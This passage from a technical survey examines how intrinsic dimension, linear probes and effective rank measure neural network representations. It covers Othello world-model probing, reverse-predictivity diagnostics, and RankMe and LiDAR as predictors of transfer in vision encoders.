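In a language model, the pointwise dimension of the representations is zero at every layer. The vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts are countable, and each layer maps them to a countable set of points. Each point that occurs has some positive probability $c$, so any ball around it has probability at least $c$, however small its radius. As the radius shrinks, the numerator in the definition (the log of the ball's probability) stays bounded while the denominator (the log of the radius) goes to minus infinity, so the ratio goes to zero.

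Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this result to images because they regard pixels as a technical approximation of continuously varying light. But taken literally, the same definition also gives zero for digital images, since there are only finitely many ways to fill a fixed grid with a fixed set of colours. The definition gives zero because it takes the limit of infinitely small distances, so the result doesn't rule out structure in text representations at larger distances.

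### What the estimates follow

The neighbour methods use only ratios of distances, and their estimates rise as those ratios get closer to 1. In the early layers of the three language models, the distances to near and more distant neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brings the ratios closer to 1. For example, if two neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, their ratio gives a TwoNN value of 5.5. Adding 1 to both distances reduces the ratio to 1.1 and raises the value to 10.5.

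Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of this change. The width of the representations can't explain it, because every layer had a width of 4,096. The average angle between the vectors also changed little. The vectors did become longer, but this could explain the change only if the expansion was uneven, because doubling every vector doubles every distance and leaves the ratios between distances the same.

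The entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, whose exponential is the effective rank, matched the intrinsic-dimension estimates best. It rose and fell through the layers much as the estimates did, in the three language models and also in three vision transformers and four convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

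A calculation in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The squared distance between two points in a Gaussian cloud is a weighted sum of squared random numbers, one for each principal component. Hadfield replaces this sum with a simpler distribution that has the same mean and variance, and finds that TwoNN should then roughly equal a participation ratio. Hadfield defines this ratio using singular values, but the weights in the sum are variances, which would give the ordinary participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues.

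The approximation is loose in either case, because it matches typical distances while TwoNN depends on the smallest ones. For one set of 1,000 points in a plane, Hadfield's measure gave 1.51 and TwoNN gave 1.94. He suggests that his measure describes the set as a whole and TwoNN describes it locally.

The match with entropy is also limited. The estimates and entropy follow similar curves across the layers of ten models, but in the DINO training run mentioned earlier, the spanning-tree estimate fell while effective rank rose. The helix shows that curvature can make these two measures very different.

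### A ribbon that changes dimension

An example that isn't in Schulte and Rügamer's paper suggests that, despite the theorem, estimates from samples of realistic size can be informative even though they don't measure the manifold's dimension.

If 20 points lie at random on a flat ribbon 1 unit long and 0.01 wide, neighbours are typically about 0.05 apart along the ribbon, which is five times its width. The distances between them are almost the same as on a line, so a neighbour method will give an estimate near 1. If a layer then stretches the ribbon a hundredfold across its width, the points will be scattered over a square and the estimate will be closer to 2, although it will be rough with so few points.

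The ribbon has dimension 2 before and after the stretch. The layer is Lipschitz, with $L = 100$, so the theorem holds. The estimate still rises because variation across the ribbon was negligible compared with the distance between samples before the stretch, but is as large as the variation along it afterward. The stretch also raises the participation ratio from about 1.0002 to 2. This shared effect may be why estimates of intrinsic dimension and spectral entropy so often move together.

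More data would reveal the ribbon's width. With 10,000 points, neighbours are roughly 0.001 apart, and the estimate is close to 2 even before the stretch. But collecting enough data quickly becomes impractical as the number of thin directions grows. An object 1 unit long and 0.01 wide in each of 20 other directions would need about $10^{23}$ points for the same spacing. A study with 10,000 inputs is therefore likely to miss many directions in which the representations vary only slightly. An early layer can make some of these directions detectable by amplifying them.

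This reading is close to what Facco and colleagues originally wanted from TwoNN. In a simulation of a molecule with $N$ atoms, the strict dimension is $3N$ if bond lengths aren't fixed, but most of those directions allow hardly any movement. They considered this number irrelevant in practice and wanted the number of "soft" directions, in which the molecule can move appreciably. The theorem doesn't apply to the number of soft directions, because that number depends on what counts as appreciable.

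The ribbon also complicates a test that Schulte and Rügamer propose for future estimators, which requires that estimates never increase across Lipschitz layers. With 20 points, an estimator could pass only by detecting the ribbon's width before the stretch, when it is barely visible in the samples, or by missing it afterwards, when it is obvious. The test is fair for a method meant to measure the manifold's dimension, but a method that correctly counts the directions visible at a given scale would fail it.

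An estimate of this kind is hard to interpret unless you know its scale. For the ResNet, Doimo found that the estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, especially in the layers where they were highest. The method also affects the estimate, even at matched scales. On 16,000 points from a noisy one-dimensional spiral, Gride gave 1.01, TwoNN 1.3 and the maximum-likelihood method 1.48. Estimates for two models or layers are therefore comparable only if they use the same method and the same set of inputs. Even then, a difference may only mean that one representation stretches some directions more than the other does, and a linear probe could often undo that stretching.

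## How is linearity measured, and what does a successful linear probe show?

Linear probes are the usual test of whether a network represents a concept linearly. But "linear" has several meanings in this research, and a probe tests only one of them.

### Four meanings of "linear"

Suppose a network receives pictures of circles and squares, each small or large. Let $x$ be a picture of a small shape, let $x'$ be the same picture with the shape made large, and let $f(x)$ be the network's representation of $x$.

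| Meaning | Condition | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Some $w$ and $b$ give $w^\top f + b > 0$ for all large shapes and $\le 0$ for all small ones | Accuracy of a linear probe |
| Directional | $f(x') - f(x) = \alpha v$, with the same $v$ for every pair | Cosines between the differences |
| Additive | $f(x') - f(x) = v$ for every pair | Vector arithmetic, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen |
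| Dominant | $f(x) = Wz(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x)$, where $z$ lists the concept values and $\varepsilon$ has little variance | Share of the representation's variance that the concepts predict |

The directional and additive definitions follow *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026). *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) calls a representation that meets the last condition a "linear world model".

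Four points are enough to show the differences between separable, directional and additive. The small circle is at (0, 0), the small square at (0, 1) and the large circle at (1, 0). If the large square is at (1, 2), a vertical line separates the sizes, but the step from small to large is (1, 0) for circles and (1, 1) for squares, so size is separable but not directional. If the large square is at (3, 1), the two steps are parallel but differ in length, so size is directional but not additive. If it is at (1, 1), the two steps are equal, so size is additive.

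Adding a third coordinate for background brightness, with a variance of 25, keeps the representation additive. Size and shape, with a variance of 0.25 each, then account for only about 2% of the total variance.

Additivity doesn't guarantee separability. If "large" and "square" add the same vector, a large circle and a small square have the same representation, so no probe can distinguish their sizes.

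To test the directional meaning, Sonthalia and colleagues collect the differences $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ between matched pairs and compare each one with the average of the others, $\hat v_{-k}$:

$$\text{direction consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_k, \hat v_{-k})$$

The score is 1 for any set of steps in the same direction and 0.71 for the steps (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Real photographs almost never differ in just one concept, so Sonthalia and colleagues pair images to minimize the total distance between paired representations, then compare the score with the score for random pairs.

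This baseline is fairly easy to beat. The average difference equals the difference between the two class averages no matter how the examples are paired, so almost any concept whose classes have different averages will score above chance. The size of the score is therefore more informative than its statistical significance.

### Strong, weak and causal forms of the hypothesis

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues popularized the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

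In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished two forms of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The strong form is that they represent all their features this way, and circular representations of weekdays already count against it. The weak form is that they represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers.

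Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) introduce the causal form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They distinguish three ideas: word pairs such as king and queen differ along a shared direction, a linear probe can measure a concept, and adding a vector can change it. They then show how the three are connected at a language model's last layer.

A language model turns a text $x$ into a final vector $\lambda(x)$ and has an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$. The probability of the next word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$, so

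$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the output vectors for woman and man, queen and king, and all similar pairs differ along one direction $\bar\gamma$, then the inner product of the context embedding $\lambda(x)$ with that direction, $\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma$, measures gender for every pair. Steering requires a vector $\bar\lambda$ that has a positive inner product with $\bar\gamma$ and a zero inner product with the direction for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as French versus English. Adding $\bar\lambda$ to $\lambda(x)$ then makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" relative to "king".

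The direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it are generally different vectors. Park and colleagues show that the two coincide under a suitable inner product (a rule for computing lengths and angles), which they estimate from the covariance of the output vectors. Under this rule, the vectors for concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Park and colleagues found such right angles in Meta's LLaMA-2. However, Lee and colleagues cite later work in which the vectors for random concepts were also nearly at right angles, as vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be.

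The training objective doesn't determine a particular inner product. Multiplying every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the angles between concept directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes a similar point about any comparison between probe weights and steering vectors. If both are (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Stretching the first axis of the representation tenfold turns the steering vector into (10, 1), and the probe weights must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine is now 0.20, although the probe and the steering vector work exactly as before.

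Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the transformations that leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear map preserves the ordinary rank of centered data and the ability to read out a concept. Cosines and effective rank are preserved only under shifts, rotations and uniform scaling. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained network has one particular set of weights, so its angles are facts about that network, but they want researchers to show that the angles recur across training runs before drawing general conclusions from them.

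Park and colleagues' theory also applies only to the last layer, whereas probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues say nobody has yet explained why. They propose that every claim of linear representation should name the model, the location within it, the feature and the dataset. The claim is true if some linear map predicts the feature from the representation with an average error on that dataset below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate question, and answering it requires changing the representation and observing the output.

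The choice of dataset can greatly affect the result. Word arithmetic with GloVe vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

### Othello: the same network, two verdicts

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip each other's discs by surrounding them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer language model on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. The model was never given the board, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

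The team then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's 512-number activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, and probes on an untrained network did only slightly worse. Small nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. The team concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels for linear probes on the same trained network. Probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were 62% to 75% accurate, depending on the layer. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy was 91% at the first layer tested and rose to more than 99%.

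The two sets of labels describe the same board, but only "mine" and "yours" are linear. Let $s$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when $s \times t = 1$, so the black cases of $(s, t)$ are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it succeeds with either set of labels.

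The 75% accuracy is also about what we would expect from a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest. By Li and colleagues' count, about 53% of squares are empty, so such a probe would be right about 76% of the time.

The conclusion about whether this model represents colour linearly also depends on which positions the researcher includes in the test. If the test included only positions with black to move, "mine" and "black" would be the same label, so a linear probe for black and white should also reach 99%.

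Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they pushed the activations along a probe's direction to change one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Flipping a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear method. So the network uses its linear representation of "mine" and "yours" to predict moves.

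Other work supports these results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and reports that probes succeed even in a one-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) used an unsupervised method to recover the board from seven language models with up to 99% accuracy. This is evidence that the models represent the board, but it doesn't show that the representation is linear.

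Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. For example, if a neuron's activation in a physics model equaled the squared distance between two objects, the model would represent distance nonlinearly. But it would represent squared distance linearly, and that is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong label.

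### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A successful probe can mislead in the other direction, because random features also make many concepts linearly readable. Suppose that nobody has trained a network, so each of its $d$ outputs is a random nonlinear function of the input, $\psi_\omega(x)$. Many smooth targets, such as an object's position, equal a weighted average over all possible functions of this kind:

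$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big]$$

The network contains a random sample of $d$ of these functions. Averaging over the sample with the same weights $\beta$ gives an estimate of $z(x)$ whose mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. That average is a linear function of the outputs, so a linear probe can compute it. Kutluozen and colleagues show that, for $k$ targets, an error of at most $\epsilon$ is possible with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

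$$d \ge \frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\delta}$$

where $K$ limits the size of the random functions and $R$ measures how hard the targets are to build from them. Halving the tolerated error doubles the width that the formula requires. The result shows that a good probe exists, but finding it from a limited number of examples may be harder.

At realistic widths, training can still make a large difference. DINOv3-B/16, a successor to DINOv2, returns 768 numbers per image. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the positions of people and animals in simple drawings from the network's outputs. The probes explained 88% of the variance in position for the trained network and 33% for an untrained copy. These probes used a fixed penalty on their weights, which put the untrained network at a disadvantage because its outputs vary less. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation,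 the figures were 91% and 66%.

But an untrained ResNet-50 scored 95%, slightly more than the trained one's 93%, and linear probes on the raw pixels explained 99.5%, with each drawing shrunk to 32 by 32. Positions were therefore linearly readable before any network had processed the images, so the probe's success on DINOv3 doesn't show that DINOv3 learned to extract them.

The choice of untrained baseline strongly affects how much of a probe's accuracy seems to come from training. Nanda and colleagues' probe on an untrained Othello network was only 34–37% accurate, although always predicting "empty" should score about 53%. Li and colleagues' untrained baseline for black and white was 71–73% accurate.

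Researchers' main worry about probes has long been that a probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn on its own, and Voita and Titov later evaluated probes partly by how much data they need. The random-features argument instead concerns the network being probed. If the network supplies enough varied features, even a simple probe will succeed.

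### Predicting the representation from the concepts

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. The first, reverse predictivity, runs the regression backwards. A normal probe predicts the concepts $z$ from the representation $f$, and its forward fit is the share of the concepts' variance that it explains. The reverse fit is the share of the representation's variance that the concepts explain:

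$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}z(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

In the helix example, a linear probe recovers position along the curve perfectly however tall the helix is, so the forward fit is always 1. The reverse fit is 0.98 for the helix stretched to ten times its height, about a third for the original, and less than 0.01 for the flattened one.

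A low reverse fit may be unavoidable when there are only a few concepts. The linear predictions from $r$ independent concept values occupy at most $r$ directions, and no $r$ directions hold more variance than the first $r$ principal components. The ceiling is therefore

$$C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

If the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1, one concept can explain at most half the variance, and two can explain at most three quarters. Dividing the reverse fit by this maximum gives the fraction of the explainable variance that the concepts account for.

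Spectral concentration measures how closely the concepts align with the leading principal components, regardless of how much variance each component explains. It is computed by rescaling the first $r$ components to equal variance and averaging the share of each component's variance that the concepts predict. The remaining test is to train a probe under one condition and apply it under another.

The team first tried these measures in a simulation. They passed two random numbers through 256 fixed random cosine waves and then through a two-layer network. They trained some networks, with or without weight decay, so that a linear readout of the outputs recovered the two numbers, and left others untrained. The last column of the table shows how well a probe trained only on points near the center fit points farther out.

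| Network with 1,024 outputs | Forward fit | Reverse fit | Spectral concentration | Fit outside the probe's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | close to 1 | 1.000 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The forward fit can't distinguish these three networks, but the reverse fit can. A readout needs large weights to use low-variance directions. Weight decay penalizes those weights, which encourages the network to give the two numbers more of its variance. So although Park and colleagues showed that accurate predictions alone don't determine the geometry, a penalty on the weights can limit which geometries the network learns.

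The other measures barely distinguish the two trained networks. Dividing by the ceiling doesn't separate them either, because the network without weight decay has a ceiling of 0.80 and reaches 99% of it. Its two leading directions correspond almost exactly to the two numbers, but about a fifth of its variance lies in other directions.

### DINOv3 on two styles of drawing

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each person or animal has two position values, which makes 12 concepts. There are 10,000 images in each of two styles, one with sea animals and one with horses. The table compares DINOv3-B/16 with untrained copies. The first four rows use each network's summary (CLS) vector, and the last two use the average of its patch vectors.

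| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fit | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse fit | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling (sea style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation within a style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation across styles | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Training clearly gave the positions a larger role, but they still explain less than a fifth of the trained network's variance, about a third of the most that any 12 numbers could explain. A general-purpose encoder has to represent much more than position, so this isn't necessarily a defect.

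Within a model family, larger models had a better forward fit and a worse reverse fit. From the small DINOv3 to the large one, the forward fit rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and the reverse fit fell from 0.26 to 0.17. On photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, DINOv3 and the image–text model CLIP reached 28–36% of their ceilings, compared with 7–11% for untrained versions.

The probe's directions carry over only partly from one style to another. Correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, which roughly halves the share of variance that the probe explains, from about 83% to 42%. Even so, Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that what training adds doesn't depend on style, because the trained network's advantage in correlation was nearly the same within a style (0.41) and across styles (0.42).

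Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale. The transferred probes' raw predictions were far worse than always guessing the average position. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new style's images, probes on the summary vector explained 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other.

Trained networks don't always do better on the cross-style test either. The correlation was 0.34 for trained CLIP and 0.31 for untrained CLIP, but 0.27 for the trained ResNet-50 and 0.46 for the untrained one. Objects occupy the same parts of the picture in both styles, which may let an untrained network transfer some information about position.

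### Where the diagnostics mislead

A high reverse fit doesn't show that a network has learned anything. On dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on black, trained DINOv3 had a higher forward fit than its untrained version (0.42 against 0.16) but a much lower reverse fit (0.09 against 0.61). The untrained network's outputs varied almost entirely along one or two directions, and simple factors such as position and size accounted for most of that variation. Even on SVG-World, raw pixels reached 42% of their ceiling, averaged over the two styles, compared with 31% for DINOv3's summary vector and 47% for the average of its patch vectors. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model, and warn against ranking encoders by them.

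The result also depends on how the researcher codes the concepts. Suppose a network places hues evenly around a circle. The reverse fit is 0.30 if the researcher codes hue as one number from 0 to 1, but a perfect 1 if the researcher uses the sine and cosine of the hue's angle.

The encoding of the factors also affected the result on 3D Shapes, a set of rendered objects that vary in hue and other factors. Trained DINOv3's reverse fit was 0.56 lower than the untrained version's when the cyclic factors were encoded as sines and cosines, but 0.08 higher when each factor was encoded as a single number. The difference between trained and untrained versions changed sign with the encoding in two of the six combinations of transformer and benchmark.

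A network can encode a factor faithfully along a curve, such as the circle, and still get a low score. Reverse fit and spectral concentration also undervalue factors that are rarely active, have little variance or share directions with other factors (superposition). Kutluozen and colleagues suggest checking for curved codes with kernel methods or intrinsic dimension, and for sparse or superposed ones with transfer tests or learned dictionaries of features. They also expect steering to fail more often under changed conditions when a representation scores poorly, but they haven't tested this.

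## Does a higher effective rank predict better transfer in vision models?

If an encoder's outputs vary along only three directions, every score a linear probe computes from them depends on those three directions. This dimensional collapse limits what the probe can read out, which is the main reason to expect higher-rank encoders to transfer better.

### What rank limits

Garrido and colleagues derive the limit for regression. Let $Y$ be the matrix of targets and $Z$ the representation matrix, both centered, and let $Z$ have ordinary rank $R$. The probe's predictions $ZW$ then have rank at most $R$, so by the Eckart–Young theorem

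$$\lVert Y - ZW \rVert^2 \ge \sum_{r>R} \sigma_r^2(Y)$$

With ten equally common classes, each coded as a column of zeros and ones, the centered $Y$ has nine equal nonzero singular values. A representation of rank 3 therefore leaves at least two thirds of the targets' variance unexplained. At rank 9 or higher, this lower bound is zero.

High accuracy is easier to reach than low squared error, because the correct class only needs the highest score. A linear classifier can perfectly separate ten classes that form tight clusters at different points on a single line, since picking the nearest cluster center is a linear rule. Rank matters more when a task's classes don't match the way the representation arranges the inputs. Cover's theorem (1965) implies that a linear classifier has a 6% chance of being able to separate eight points with random yes-or-no labels if the points vary along one direction,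 a 50% chance with three directions and a 100% chance with seven.

High rank is still not sufficient for transfer. If a network gave every image a random vector, the rank would be high and a probe with enough directions could fit any training labels, but the probe would do no better than chance on new images. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) gives a more general reason, which is that an encoder must keep two inputs apart whenever some later task needs different answers for them, so its usefulness depends on which tasks come later. For example, an encoder with fifty directions that record only color would be useless for recognizing shape.

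The bound also concerns ordinary rank and training accuracy, while RankMe measures effective rank and is meant to predict test accuracy on other datasets. To connect the two, Garrido and colleagues make three assumptions, which they check empirically: probes don't overfit, better projector outputs come with better encoder outputs, and rank on the training images correlates with rank on new ones. The third held closely on most datasets, with correlations above 0.99, but less well on Stanford Cars, whose images overlap little with ImageNet.

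### RankMe's original evidence

In a study first released in 2022, Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 encoders for 100 passes through ImageNet with five self-supervised methods. SimCLR pulls together views of the same image and pushes different images apart. VICReg controls the variances and covariances of the embeddings. Two other methods are variants that connect SimCLR and VICReg. DINO trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself.

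Within each method, linear-probe accuracy generally rose with RankMe, most clearly for DINO. The pattern was similar with a small nonlinear classifier on scene photographs and with nearest neighbours on ImageNet. But some full-rank models performed poorly, and on Stanford Cars the best VICReg model didn't have the highest rank.

The team tested whether rank could be used to choose a training setting without labels. In each of nine sweeps, they varied one setting and selected the model with the highest rank, or the first to reach the maximum if several tied. The table gives the selected models' average accuracy, in percent, over ImageNet and ten other datasets.

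| Setting varied | Selected by ImageNet labels | Selected by RankMe | Selected by α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.7 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| VICReg, view-matching weight | 68.7 | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.9 | 68.7 | 63.4 |
| VICReg, weight decay | 68.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.7 | 67.5 | 64.9 |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 68.7 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 68.8 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
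| DINO, teacher temperature | 72.0 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.5 | 72.5 | 68.3 |

On average, RankMe's choices scored 0.4 points lower than the label-based choices, and α-ReQ's scored 2.2 points lower. The sweeps contained clearly worse models, some of which α-ReQ chose, so RankMe's small average loss wasn't just due to the models being about equally good. Losses on single datasets could be larger. In the first sweep, RankMe's choice scored 51.1% on Stanford Cars, against 55.7% for the label-based choice.

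Two details of these results look like evaluation faults. Every selected model scored exactly 75.0% on the Food-101 dataset, so that dataset can't distinguish between them. In the SimCLR weight-decay sweep, the model chosen by α-ReQ scored only 32.3% on ImageNet, although on all ten other datasets it was within two points of the model chosen using labels. A failed probe would explain the low ImageNet score better than a bad encoder would, and that score accounts for nearly all of α-ReQ's deficit in that row.

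Garrido and colleagues also have evidence against α-ReQ besides that row. According to its theory, representations are better when their eigenvalues fall with an exponent $\alpha$ near 1, but they found no clear trend in accuracy as $\alpha$ approached 1. When they computed $\alpha$ on the projector's outputs, accuracy tended to be better at lower $\alpha$, which corresponds to higher rank.

### Where RankMe does less well

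Thilak and colleagues tested RankMe on more methods, including I-JEPA and data2vec, which learn by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an input. The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric and ImageNet linear-probe accuracy. The middle column shows the results when RankMe is computed on altered training views instead of clean images.

| Models | RankMe | RankMe on altered views | LiDAR |
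|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, all settings varied at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, end of training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

For data2vec, RankMe ordered only about 61% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The model selected using RankMe scored 48.7%, while the one selected using LiDAR scored 59.4% and the best model scored 60.4%. In I-JEPA runs, effective rank rose early and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from where rank was highest.

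LiDAR's advantage in correlation almost disappears when all of I-JEPA's settings vary at random. Thilak and colleagues argue that this test is more realistic, because varying one setting leaves the others at already tuned values. Selecting a model by LiDAR still gave better results than selecting by RankMe. The best model had 69.0% accuracy, while the one selected by LiDAR had 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on which of I-JEPA's two encoders supplied the vectors, and the one selected by both versions of RankMe had 53.4%. Tau measures agreement over the whole list, so a metric that separates bad models from decent ones can have a high tau even if the model it ranks first is far from the best. The points in this test are checkpoints from only 20 runs, so they aren't independent.

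The VICReg results compare different runs at the same stage of training, which avoids the time trend. RankMe's tau fell from 0.45 after 20 passes to 0.21 after 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.53 to 0.81. But LiDAR worked well here only when computed from the encoder's outputs. When computed from VICReg's high-dimensional projector outputs, it sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy.

As of 2026, effective rank looks useful for comparing runs of some training methods but unreliable otherwise. Mordacq and colleagues report that RankMe works poorly on I-JEPA, while LiDAR works well if the training views are available.

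In two medical studies, the effective rank of encoders didn't match their performance. In *Manekko* (2026), 3DINO had by far the highest normalized effective rank of the encoders for 3D scans but performed worse than three others across 15 datasets. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), ordering four encoders by rank gave a different result from ordering them by disease detection. Both studies compare different training methods, which Garrido and colleagues advise against, so they confirm that warning more than they refute RankMe.

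*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) examines 13 training runs in which the encoder got worse over time, a decline confirmed by several kinds of readout, including nonlinear ones. RankMe rose in all 13 runs, and in 11 of them after centering. Anyone who used RankMe to decide when to stop would have kept training in every run. Because the runs were selected for their decline, the result can't show how often this happens.

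### Yadav's 52 classifiers

Yadav compares 52 ImageNet classifiers across architectures, all trained with labels, and reports a positive relationship. He measures effective rank as the participation ratio of the final representation.

| Images | Correlation with accuracy | After controlling for model size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The models were trained on ImageNet, so the ImageNet row isn't evidence about transfer. The CIFAR-10 row could be, but the study doesn't explain how it measured accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten categories using classifiers with ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

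Even after controlling for size, the 13 families also differ in other ways, such as training recipe and output width. If each family counts as only one observation, the most pessimistic assumption, the 95% interval for the controlled ImageNet correlation is about 0.15 to 0.90. The interval for the uncontrolled correlation of 0.50 includes zero.

Yadav also claims that the relationship is causal. He trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, then added noise to the activations just before the classifier. He reports a correlation of −0.94 between the change in participation ratio and the change in accuracy, pooled over 21 combinations of model and noise level. Noise raised the ratio and lowered accuracy, whereas across models, higher ratios accompany better accuracy.

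Noise can produce this correlation even if dimension has no effect. Suppose a cloud of points has covariance eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1. Adding independent noise with variance 4 in every direction changes them to 8, 6, 5 and 5, and the participation ratio rises from 2.91 to 3.84. Adding noise with variance 16 in the first direction alone changes them to 20, 2, 1 and 1, and the ratio falls to 1.42. Either kind of noise can push points across a class boundary, so accuracy can fall whether the dimension rises or falls.

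The results for individual networks also fit poorly with a causal effect of dimension. At the highest noise level, ResNet-18's ratio rose from 9.8 to about 229, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. ResNet-34 behaved similarly. DenseNet-121 lost 75.7 points, so it accounts for most of the variation in accuracy behind the pooled correlation.

Yadav also trained these three architectures separately on CIFAR-10 to higher accuracy, and their participation ratios were less than half as large. ResNet-18 had 94.4% accuracy and a ratio of 4.1 in this experiment, compared with 86.8% and 9.8 in the other. The training settings presumably differed, but for the same architecture and dataset, the more accurate network had the lower participation ratio.

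Yadav's test in the other direction is more informative. He kept only the leading principal components and left the classifier unchanged. The three networks' accuracy changed by at most 0.15 points with nine components but fell by 2.1 to 3.2 points with eight. Ten class averages can span at most nine directions, so the argument from rank predicts roughly this result. Removing a direction that separates classes should lower accuracy, and directions beyond those nine should hardly matter for this task.

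### Training methods that raise rank

Some training methods spread the representation on purpose. VICReg adds two penalties to the term that matches different views of an image. For embeddings with $d$ coordinates, they are

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\max\Big(0,\,1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Z_i)}\Big), \qquad c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(Z_i,Z_j)^2$$

VICReg's variance penalty is zero only when every coordinate has a standard deviation of at least 1, so it penalizes giving all images the same output. The covariance penalty discourages coordinates from repeating one another. If both reach zero, the covariance matrix is diagonal with no small values on the diagonal, so the embeddings have full rank. VICReg therefore optimizes almost the same property that RankMe measures, which may be why RankMe distinguishes trained VICReg models so poorly.

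A penalty like this doesn't guarantee a high rank. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tracks effective rank during training, using five random seeds per method. Runs trained only to match views of the same image stayed at low rank. Pushing the representations of different images apart raised the rank but didn't stabilize it. An explicit penalty usually kept the rank high, but in one configuration the matching term outweighed the penalty and the rank settled low.

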